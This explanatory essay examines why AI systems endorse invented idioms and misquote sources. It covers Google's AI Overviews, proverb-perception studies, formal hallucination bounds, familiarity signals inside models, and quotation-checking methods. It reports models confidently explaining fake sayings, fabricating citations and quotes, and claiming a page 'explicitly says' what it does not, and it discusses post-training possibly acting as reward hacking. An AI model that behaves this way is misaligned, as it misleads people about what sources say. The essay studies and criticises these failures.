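Google set out to withhold AI Overviews where there is little web content. This prevents some bad answers, but the person searching doesn't learn why there is no answer. It also worked unevenly. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* describes a writer who asked about "Never send an AI to do a human's job" and was told that an AI Overview was "not available for this search". A colleague got an explanation that cited Agent Smith from *The Matrix*. When the writer changed the phrase to a "man's job", an explanation appeared, but a "woman's job" produced none. Evidence that people use these phrases seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

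The colleague's answer was partly useful, because the phrase reverses a line that Agent Smith speaks in the film. Someone puzzled by the phrase would learn more from that than from no answer.

The reply Schwartz reported in October 2026, which suggested a possible typo, is an improvement because it questions the query. But random typing is much easier to recognize than an invented proverb made of ordinary words. Schwartz thinks it is sometimes better to admit not knowing, and that AI rarely does. Neither Schwartz nor Mehta tested invented sayings, so their reports don't show how often Google still endorses one.

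### How the form of a saying misleads people

People also mistake invented sayings for real ones. The folklorist Shirley Arora studied this in "The Perception of Proverbiality" (1984) and argued that people are more likely to take a statement for a proverb if it has more of the features typical of proverbs, such as metaphor, rhyme, alliteration, old-fashioned words and certain grammatical patterns.

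*Proverbial markers and their significance for linguistic proverb definitions* (Spellerberg, 2022) summarizes the experiment, in which Arora gave 46 Spanish speakers a questionnaire containing 23 invented sayings and two existing proverbs. For the Spanish version of "all that glitters is not gold", 96 percent said they either knew it or didn't know it but considered it a proverb. Only 70 percent said the same of the rarer proverb, "It's better to arrive on time than to be invited".

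Twelve of the inventions scored higher than this rarer proverb, and at least 75 percent of the participants rated nine of them as proverbs or probable proverbs. Three inventions that expressed proverbial wisdom in plain language scored lowest. Anyone relying on these speakers to identify real proverbs would have accepted several fakes before reaching one of the two real ones.

The figures combine "I know it" with "I don't know it, but it's a proverb", so they don't show that people falsely remembered hearing the invented sayings. Some participants may only have meant that a sentence had the form of a proverb. Arora's items also expressed different thoughts, so people may have rejected some for their content rather than their form.

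Spellerberg therefore expressed the same thought in several forms, including old German proverbs that are no longer used. Twenty-four German speakers each read one version of each of 25 items within a short passage and rated how proverbial it seemed from 1 to 7.

| Version | Example, translated | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Old proverb | A great wind often brings only a little rain | 4.14 |
| Invented, with a metaphor and a typical sentence pattern | What looks like a wolf at first is often just a dachshund when you look closely | 4.27 |
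| Invented, with a metaphor only | Seen up close, the wolf is often just a dachshund | 3.88 |
| Invented, with a typical sentence pattern only | What looks bad beforehand is often harmless afterward | 3.53 |
| Plain paraphrase | Afterward, nothing is as bad as people feared | 2.66 |

The small differences near the top could easily be chance with so few participants, but the plain paraphrases scored clearly lower. Spellerberg asked people how proverbial a sentence seemed, not whether they knew it, so this is evidence about the effect of form and doesn't measure mistaken belief. It does suggest that a well-made invention can sound as much like a proverb as a real one that people have forgotten.

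The badger sentence has an animal metaphor and the same opening as "You can't teach an old dog new tricks", so a reader who sees Google call it an idiom has little reason to be suspicious. Hosseini and colleagues made some of the fake idioms in their Persian test by changing one word in a real idiom. For example, they changed "moon" to "sun" in "the moon won't stay behind the clouds".

Some scholars would object that an invented saying can be a proverb. Spellerberg, for example, counts a sentence with suitable form and content as a proverb from the first time somebody uses it as one, however few people know it. Under this definition, a system that called a newly invented saying a proverb might be right as soon as someone used it that way. But Spellerberg also distinguishes proverbs that many speakers can name from those that are not yet established. A person who looks up a saying generally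 wants to know whether it is established, and they can't learn that from the word "proverb" alone.

### One answer written three ways

Google took Willison's invented "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" to mean that even a harmless or well-intentioned person can't stop a large, destructive event. A system could offer that reading as an endorsement or as a labeled interpretation, or it could refuse to give one:

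- Endorsement: "This saying means that a harmless or well-meaning person can't stop a disaster."
- Labeled interpretation: "I don't know of an established saying with this wording. As a metaphor, it could mean that a harmless or well-meaning person can't stop a disaster. If you heard someone say it, what were they talking about?"
- Refusal: "That isn't a real saying, so I can't explain it."

Willison knew that the phrase was new, so the endorsement couldn't mislead him. The endorsement would do more harm to someone learning English who had found the phrase in a novel. The learner would get a plausible meaning, but might then use the phrase in conversation and expect people to recognize it. The refusal would prevent that, but it wouldn't help the learner understand the novel. The labeled interpretation would give the learner a plausible meaning and warn that the phrase may not be an established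 saying.

Now suppose that people in one fishing town really do use this saying for handsome boats that are no use in a storm, but nobody has ever written it down. A woman who heard it from her grandfather asks what it means. An AI that endorses the saying is right that it exists, but only by luck, and gets the meaning wrong. She may well conclude that her grandfather was misusing it.

The refusal is worse for her because it denies the existence of a saying she has heard. It also requires the most evidence of the three answers, and a failed web search isn't enough when the saying might be local and unrecorded.

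The only claim in the labeled interpretation is that the system doesn't know of the saying, which is true. The reading is still wrong, but the system has told her it is a guess, and the question at the end gives her a chance to mention the boats.

A more modest refusal, such as "I don't know that saying", would also avoid the false denial. It is shorter than the labeled interpretation and about as good for someone who only wants to know whether a phrase is established. The interpretation is worth adding when the person wants to understand the words.

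Labels are useful only if they differ from one answer to another. Google's results page already carried the warning "Generative AI is experimental", which Android Authority considered inadequate. Readers can't tell from such a general warning whether a particular phrase is established. Orland found that Google handled "when you see a tortoise, spin in a circle" much better, replying that the phrase "doesn't have a widely recognized, specific meaning" before offering some guesses. He thought users would have been less upset if every explanation of a made-up phrase had included that kind of context.

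The label's position also matters because many people read these summaries quickly and trust them. A post on Doug Belshaw's blog describes having to caution a family doctor who had looked something up during a consultation. If the label comes first, even a reader who stops after one sentence will see it. But a system must be able to tell established sayings from unfamiliar ones to label only the answers that need it.

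## How a language model comes to call a phrase real from memory

To put a warning only on the explanations that need one, a system has to tell established sayings from unfamiliar ones. A language model that answers without searching can rely only on the effects of its training. These include something like a sense of familiarity, which researchers have found in several models. This is useful, but it is not a record of anyone using the phrase.

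### What training leaves behind

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of real text, and software adjusts the model's numbers slightly each time to make the actual next word more probable. Each copy of "a stitch in time saves nine" changes the numbers in roughly the same way, so after thousands of copies the first few words almost determine the model's prediction of the rest. The resulting model, called a base model, can then produce the proverb exactly, though it has no list of the texts that contained it.

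A sentence that appears once in the training data changes the model only slightly, and training on later text can easily undo that change. The model mostly retains what the sentence had in common with other sentences, such as its subject and style. When asked for the sentence, the model tends to produce a likely one with those features.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation as an example. He completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, with the title "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT got the field and university right, but it gave the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is not the title of any dissertation by Kalai. Two other models gave different titles again, one placing the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and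 the other at MIT in 2007.

Some parts of a model matter more for one fact than for another. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components of OLMo-7B through pretraining and found that the model first relied on general-purpose components, which later specialized, some in particular facts. Such a component helps the model produce an answer, but it isn't a copy of the page where the answer appeared.

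A model can also learn mistakes through repetition. So many pages wrongly credit the golf joke to Mark Twain that a model could learn the attribution about as firmly as it learns a common idiom.

### Estimating what the training text missed

Even a very large training text leaves things out. Alan Turing devised a standard way to estimate how much is missing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collector writes down 100 proverbs as people say them, including repeats, and 20 of them appear in the notebook exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next proverb will be new to the notebook is 20 out of 100, or 20 percent.

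We can see why by removing one entry from the notebook and treating it as the next proverb the collector hears. It counts as new if it is missing from the other 99 entries, which is true only of the 20 proverbs that appear once. If we do this for each entry in turn, 20 of the 100 are new.

The estimate measures how often new proverbs will turn up, not how many there are. The missing 20 percent could be thirty fairly common proverbs or three thousand rare ones. The estimate also depends on keeping duplicates. If Margaret Bryant's successors had thrown out every duplicate slip, each proverb would have appeared once, and the formula would have given a 100 percent chance that the next proverb anyone heard would be new.

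### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this estimate to a model's training text. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model produces.) They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. To make the case as favorable to the model as possible, they assume that the training text contains no errors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

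1. By the Good-Turing estimate, the share of future statements that the training text doesn't contain is about the share of training statements that appear exactly once.
2. A well-trained base model is approximately calibrated, meaning that the statements it gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often. It must therefore produce unseen statements about as often as real text does.
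3. The facts are arbitrary, so the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true.
4. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false.

The resulting lower bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

If half the lunches described in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of the lunches it describes wrong. This estimate is subject to two corrections. One is small when there are many more possible falsehoods than facts, and the other shrinks as the training text grows.

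The source of a quotation is usually an arbitrary fact in this sense. A remark that one local newspaper printed in 1931 probably appears rarely, if at all, in the training text. For facts that appear often, such as the source of a line from *Hamlet*, the bound is close to zero and gives no reason to expect errors.

By the same reasoning, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references to books and articles. People want others to know about what they publish, and even an uncited paper tends to appear on its writer's web page and in several indexes. Yet Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to a second cause: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from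 the same text. Repetition seems to help. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references when asked about scientific topics with broad consensus.

### Where the bound applies

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that people with predictable eating habits break this assumption, because a model can learn the habits and make fewer mistakes. Sayings break it too, because a model can tell that "You can't lick a badger twice" is more likely to be an English proverb than a random string of words is. But as the experiments with invented proverbs showed, this knowledge can also make a well-built fake more convincing.

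They also relax the assumption, but *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis of the bound, points out that one weaker version has an error term that grows with the number of training documents. Once that number is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, the formula no longer guarantees any hallucinations, though they may still occur.

The proof's definition of a fact is a more serious difficulty for questions about phrases. Kalai and Vempala count as a fact anything that the source of the training documents has some chance of producing. A proverb that people in one county say but never write down has no chance of appearing, so a model that produced it would be hallucinating by this definition, even though the proverb is real. If the documents credited Marilyn Monroe with Laurel Thatcher Ulrich's sentence, the definition would count that misattribution as a fact. It is reasonable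 to set such cases aside in an idealized proof, but they are most of the problem when judging whether a phrase exists.

The bound also does not explain the badger episode very well, because it concerns what a model produces without a prompt, and the people who tested Google supplied the phrase themselves. Kalai and Vempala treat prompts like this as a separate cause of error. Their example is "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. Writers who start a sentence like that rarely finish it by admitting they have no idea, so the model's training data contains few examples of such an admission.

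### Producing a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know". They begin with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. In their version, half of the statements are valid and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible errors.

Any language model can serve as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. The judge accepts a statement if its probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. For a model without prompts, they prove that

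rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors for each valid statement, the model is perfectly calibrated, and it misjudges 10 percent of the statements in the test. It must then produce errors at least 19.9 percent of the time.

The proof covers the two ways of misjudging a statement. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gave it a fairly high probability and is therefore fairly likely to write it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements that it rates as unlikely, and most of those are false.

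For arbitrary facts, a base model's error rate depends on the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times.

The result helps explain why a model asked for a Persian idiom might offer one that nobody uses. If it can't tell real idioms from plausible inventions, it will give some probability to the inventions. But a model that did well on this judging task could still fail on the badger sentence. The errors in the task are random, while Jenner's sentence imitates a proverb, and Hosseini and colleagues created invented idioms by changing a single word in some real ones.

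Both proofs also depend on calibration, which post-training often reduces. Post-training is the stage in which engineers turn a base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or software rate highly. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

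*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a program that usually says "I don't know" fails to give the right answer to many questions but doesn't make a false claim about any of them. Somebody asking about a saying can accept not getting an answer.

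### Why models guess when they could abstain

Language models often explain a phrase they don't know instead of saying that they don't know it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model always does better on these tests by guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

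The 2026 version of the work adds an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions and then tried a simple precaution. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below follow from the scores they report.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
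| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The cautious version of GPT-5 made fewer than a third as many errors as the original, so most people checking a quotation would prefer it. A ranking by correct answers alone would put it lower. This is good evidence that common tests discourage abstaining, but weaker evidence that they caused the guessing, because the experiment didn't include training a model under a different grading scheme.

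Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) came closer to testing the cause. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.) Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some base and some post-trained. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent after post-training. Asking for citations also increased invention by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect.

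A model that offers few citations can't invent many, so the low rate for base models doesn't mean they knew which citations were real. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because the citation-checking software sometimes failed to find real works. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. His verdict on whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may just be better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they don't have.

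*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a model "does not choose between answering and not answering", because generating text is all it can do, and that rewards can't change this. The paper is right that a model answering from memory has no separate step in which it looks for a source and finds none. But "I don't know that saying" is also text, and training can make it more or less probable. In the 2026 experiment, models abstained more often when the question offered more credit for abstaining, which is hard to explain if they can only guess.

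### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model can abstain in the right places only if something inside it differs between familiar and unfamiliar items. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

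They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, some components were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a "known" component responds to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" one to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". This is encouraging because each false title differs from the real one by a single word, as many fake idioms do.

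Changing these components changed the models' answers. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smaller model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could even make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about a player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" component seems to work partly by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name, so they extract fewer facts about it.

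*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post that builds on both studies, Claude refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. According to a review of Anthropic's paper, the name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. The same could happen with quotations. Twain's name is very familiar, so a question about what he said may switch off the refusal whether or not the model has memorized the words.

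These signals don't measure whether something exists. The items that Ferrando's team labeled unknown were real entries from Wikidata that the model couldn't answer questions about. The "unknown" components were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training. Strong activity in such a component therefore suggests that the model has little to recall, which is true of both an invented saying and a real one from a small town.

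Familiarity doesn't guarantee correct knowledge either. In the post on Gemma, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Its familiarity signals worked the same way for that mistake as for correct facts.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025 many people noticed that chatbots would say there was a seahorse emoji, although none exists. The chatbots often tried to print it and produced a tropical fish, a horse or a dragon, and some then apologized and tried again several times. Many people also falsely remember a seahorse emoji.

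There is no seahorse emoji, but every part of a question about one is familiar to a language model. The word "seahorse" appears many times in its training text, and there are emoji for a dolphin, an octopus, a crab and a blowfish, so a seahorse would fit the pattern. The training text may also include people's false memories of the emoji. The model probably recognizes the parts and the pattern but has no separate signal that the combination is missing. An invented saying made of ordinary words, with the rhythm of a proverb, could mislead it in the same way.

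The mistake about the emoji is much easier to correct than one about a saying, because the Unicode Consortium publishes a complete list of standard emoji. The chatbots' attempts to print the emoji also exposed the mistake, since a model can't print a character that doesn't exist. When a model prints an invented saying, the result looks exactly like a real one.

### Whether models can report what they recognize

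A signal inside a model helps the person asking only if it affects the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each item, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" component reduced this tendency, but the signal didn't control the answer by default. The researchers also found a component in a chat model that was related to wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

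*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. But the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that frontier models of late 2025 were still overconfident. When the instructions set a penalty equivalent to three points or more for a wrong answer, all four models abstained more often, but they still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

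A model's judgments can also shift with the surrounding text. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models lists of 100 statements to treat as true, then asked about other statements that were actually true. Some lists used claims from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used newly invented names. The invented lists generally made models give up more of their correct judgments, often over half. The fictional statements were no more true than the invented ones, so familiarity seems to have made the difference. A model's judgment of a proverb may likewise depend on whether the conversation already contains several made-up ones.

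### Recall as evidence

Suppose engineers fixed the reporting problem and built a model that recognizes 95 percent of established English idioms and mistakenly recognizes 5 percent of invented ones. If half of the phrases people ask about are established, a phrase the model recognizes has a 95 percent chance of being established. If only one in twenty is established, because most people asking are testing the system, that chance falls to 50 percent. The model would also mistakenly recognize more than 5 percent of phrases invented to sound like proverbs.

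So recognition can be real evidence, much as a well-read person's memory is. How good it is depends on the claim.

A model's memory is most useful for judging whether a phrase is in common use. A model learns a phrase mainly through repetition, and a phrase that is common among English speakers should appear many times in its training text. Failing to recognize a phrase is therefore fairly good evidence that it isn't common in English generally. It is poor evidence about whether the phrase is used in one county, in one family or in a language with little written text. Recognizing a phrase isn't enough to tell when it was used, which group used it, or whether it came from a thousand independent speakers or a thousand copies of one article. Engineers remove many duplicates from training text, which helps with exact copies but not with a story that each newspaper rewrites.

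If a model strongly recognizes a long, exact wording, the words probably appeared somewhere, though the model may have blended two sources. Failure to recognize the wording is almost no evidence that it never appeared, because the model is unlikely to remember a phrase that occurred only once in its training data.

Recognition is weaker evidence that people use a phrase, since a model also learns phrases that people only mention. The training data of models trained since April 2025 probably includes "You can't lick a badger twice" many times, nearly always in articles explaining that it is fake. Such a model might recognize the sentence and, in a bad case, repeat its supposed meaning without saying that the phrase was made up.

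Recall deserves the least trust when a model attributes a sentence to someone. The model may have learned to link the sentence to a name from the original work, from a mistake people copied for a century, or only because the sentence sounds like that person. A sense of familiarity doesn't distinguish between these. Only a link learned from the original work is evidence that the person said the words, and someone has to find that work to know the link came from it.

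Recall does not count as attestation in any of these cases, because nobody else can inspect it. Bernadette Paton's memory of how she spoke in the 1970s did not count at the OED for the same reason.

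## What search and source-checking add

Unlike a model's memory, retrieval can supply a page that somebody else can open and read. But an answer can cite the right page and still misquote it. In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. The answer's "Key Quotes" section attributed one statement to a union leader and another to the city council, each with a link to a BBC article. The union leader had made the same point in noticeably different words. The council's statement wasn't in the cited article, and the BBC couldn't find it anywhere else.

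The example comes from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

### From a question to a cited answer

A system with retrieval takes roughly five steps to produce an answer like the one about Birmingham, and a real source can turn into a false quotation at any of them:

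1. Software turns the question into search terms. If the question already credits the words to the wrong person, the search will tend to find pages with the same mistake.
2. A search engine returns pages. These may include copies, quotation websites and satire. They may not include the original, because some publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect pages.
3. The system selects passages for the model to read. A passage that begins "she added" may have lost the speaker's name.
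4. The model writes the answer. It can copy a sentence exactly, but it produces the copy by the same word-by-word prediction as everything else, so a likelier word can replace the real one.
5. The system attaches a citation. The link may lead to a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the quotation.

In the Birmingham answer, the search had found an article that reported the union leader's remark, so her words most likely changed when the model wrote the answer. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt the details of academic references while processing the results. Readers usually can't tell when this has happened, because they see the finished answer and not the retrieved passages. A researcher who tested four early AI search engines told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that it wasn't clear how often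 they relied on the retrieved text and how often they were "veering off". One remedy is to let the model choose the sentence but have ordinary software copy it from the page.

### Support for a statement

AI researchers often judge grounding, the link between a statement and its source, by a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The system must supply a source passage, P, with its statement, s, and the statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

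Their main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but the statement passes because anyone can work it out from the dates. If a chatbot says only "he was 25 years old", the evaluator first uses the conversation to work out who "he" is and which moment the chatbot means.

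This standard is sensible for most factual statements, but it is too loose for quotations because it lets the evaluator draw inferences. The BBC article supports the statement that the union leader objected to pay cuts of up to £8,000, but it doesn't justify putting new words in quotation marks under her name. A strict listener could catch an invented quotation by treating the quotation marks as part of the claim, but an evaluator who compares only meanings will accept it.

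Rashkin and colleagues also leave the quality of the source to other tests. If a web page wrongly credits the golf joke to Mark Twain, the statement "according to this page, Twain said it" is still grounded in the source. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide smaller distortions. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores answers on a five-level scale because an answer may reverse a claim in the source or drop an important qualifier from it.

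An exact quotation can also fail to support the statement next to it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 invented clinical questions. They told each model to follow every claim with a short quotation copied word for word from the guideline sections. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. In one answer, it advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommended the aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks.

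Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the model had read. When the researchers searched those sections for further support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 percent. So the model hadn't invented most of its claims, but a doctor relying only on the quotations couldn't have known that.

### Checking the words

A companion to the broadcasters' study, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), requires that quotations "match exactly the words used in the cited source" and that the answer name the right speaker. Software can do the first part of this check, and a person or a model has to do the rest:

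1. Normalize both texts, so that differences in capital letters, spacing or the style of quotation marks and dashes don't matter.
2. Search the source for the quotation as one unbroken string.
3. Read the surrounding text to confirm who is speaking and in what context.
4. Accept the quotation, remove the quotation marks and present it as a paraphrase, or withhold it.

The rules for normalizing text greatly affect how many quotations match. In the medical test, 45 percent of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the guidelines character for character. Ignoring case, spacing and the guidelines' own reference marks, and allowing a few cuts, raised this to 69 percent. Those changes seem harmless, and treating British and American spellings as the same usually is too, except for someone studying how a writer spelled.

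An ellipsis makes a quotation riskier to accept. Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces appear in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces shorter than ten characters. Suppose a minister said, "This government would never, under any circumstances, support the bill." The quotation "This government would … support the bill" passes their rule but reverses the minister's position, so somebody has to read the omitted words.

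Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of Unite, as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". According to the EBU report, the BBC article quoted her as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". After normalizing, the software searches the article for Perplexity's whole quotation and doesn't find it. The longest run of words that the two versions share is "of up to £8,000".

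The quotation names the right speaker and makes nearly the same point, so an editor could remove the quotation marks and call it a paraphrase. Even then, "compensation" is a slightly doubtful substitute for "mitigation", since an employer can soften a pay cut without compensating anyone, for instance by phasing it in. It would be better to quote Graham exactly, because the actual words are on the page.

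Other examples from the same report fail in different places:

| Quotation in the answer | Words in the source | Speaker and context | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, a Birmingham council spokesperson on support for employees | Absent | No source has the council saying it | Withhold |
| Perplexity, EU membership criteria "remain unmet" | The criteria "are not up for negotiation" | Names no speaker, though the source credits the European Parliament | Restore the words and name the speaker |
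| ChatGPT, Ukraine's minerals deal is "balanced and fair" | Present | Credits Volodymyr Zelensky, but the source credits his minister Yulia Svyrydenko | Correct the name |
| Gemini, a Radio France remark on Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute | Similar, with words added | The segment was satire | Restore the words and say it was a joke |

The phrase about the minerals deal would pass any check that looked only for the exact words. The altered line about membership criteria is inaccurate even as a paraphrase, because failing to meet a requirement is different from being unable to negotiate it.

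Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, shows that asking another model whether a source contains a quotation is a poor substitute for searching the source. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, changed only the page number, and gave fourteen model configurations the passage and the text of the wrong page. On the court opinions, the models detected between 37 and 61 percent of the mismatches.

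Most of these passages quoted the cited case directly. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one, the quoted words were missing from the page 92 percent of the time. One passage quoted a court on reading statements in context, but the cited page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and reported that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation. It seems to have treated a page from the right case as sufficient evidence for the quotation.

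Telling the models to look for the quoted words helped. On the court opinions, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of valid citations it wrongly rejected also rose, from 11.6 to 16.9 percent. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software has reliably found strings in pages for decades. Searching the whole opinion would often have found the right page too, since the quotations were real and only the page numbers were false. Models are more useful for judging afterwards whether the words support the point.

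### Searching a model's training text

Anyone can search the training text of some models. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that does this, with indexes covering 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase such as "lick a badger twice" next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search, and their positions in the list give the number of occurrences. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens. Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

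*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to compare an OLMo model's answer with the model's training text, which is public. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in that text, keeps those made up of the least common words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

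A match is better evidence than the model's sense of familiarity because a person can open the document. A match can also show that a phrase existed by a certain date. OLMo 2's training text was complete before Jenner posted the badger sentence in April 2025, so a match there would prove that somebody had written the sentence earlier.

A match would show only that the expression occurs in the documents. The documents might be copies of one page, or their writers might only mention the expression rather than use it, and a matching quotation doesn't show that the person credited said the words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as "supporting evidence or citations", or as the cause of the model's answer. When the tool matches a statement about Seattle's Space Needle, they suggest reading the document and checking which website it came from.

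OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches to keep the display tidy, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the resulting highlighted phrase may appear nowhere in the collection. If one document has "never trust a dancing bear" and another has "a dancing bear at noon", the tool could highlight "never trust a dancing bear at noon" as a single phrase. A person checking a saying should therefore search for the complete string.

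Failing to find a match is weak evidence too. OLMoTrace doesn't let a match continue past a period, so it can't match "For sale: baby shoes. Never worn." as a whole, even if many documents contain it. Changed words also interfere with matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. Long matches broke into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A misremembered word in the middle of a quotation would presumably have a similar effect.

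### Finding the source of a real quotation

The best-known test of whether AI search can trace quotations is now two years old. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, part of Columbia University, took ten passages from each of 20 publications and asked ChatGPT's new search feature where each passage came from. The center chose passages that Google or Bing could trace, with the original article among the first three results. As CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports, ChatGPT gave partly or entirely wrong answers for 153 of the 200 and admitted that it couldn't answer only 7 times. (CJR is the *Columbia Journalism Review*.)

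Forty of the passages came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for its search. Blocking can't be the main explanation for the wrong answers, because at least 113 of them concerned publishers that allowed the crawler. But it did lead to one of the odder errors. When asked about a *New York Times* article on whales, ChatGPT cited a website that had copied the whole article without credit. A string search of that page would have found the quoted words, even though the page was not their source.

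The answers were also inconsistent. ChatGPT credited one *Washington Post* passage to the *New York Times*, then identified it correctly when the researchers asked again. OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product". That may be true, but a quotation researcher needs a search engine to find the source of a passage.

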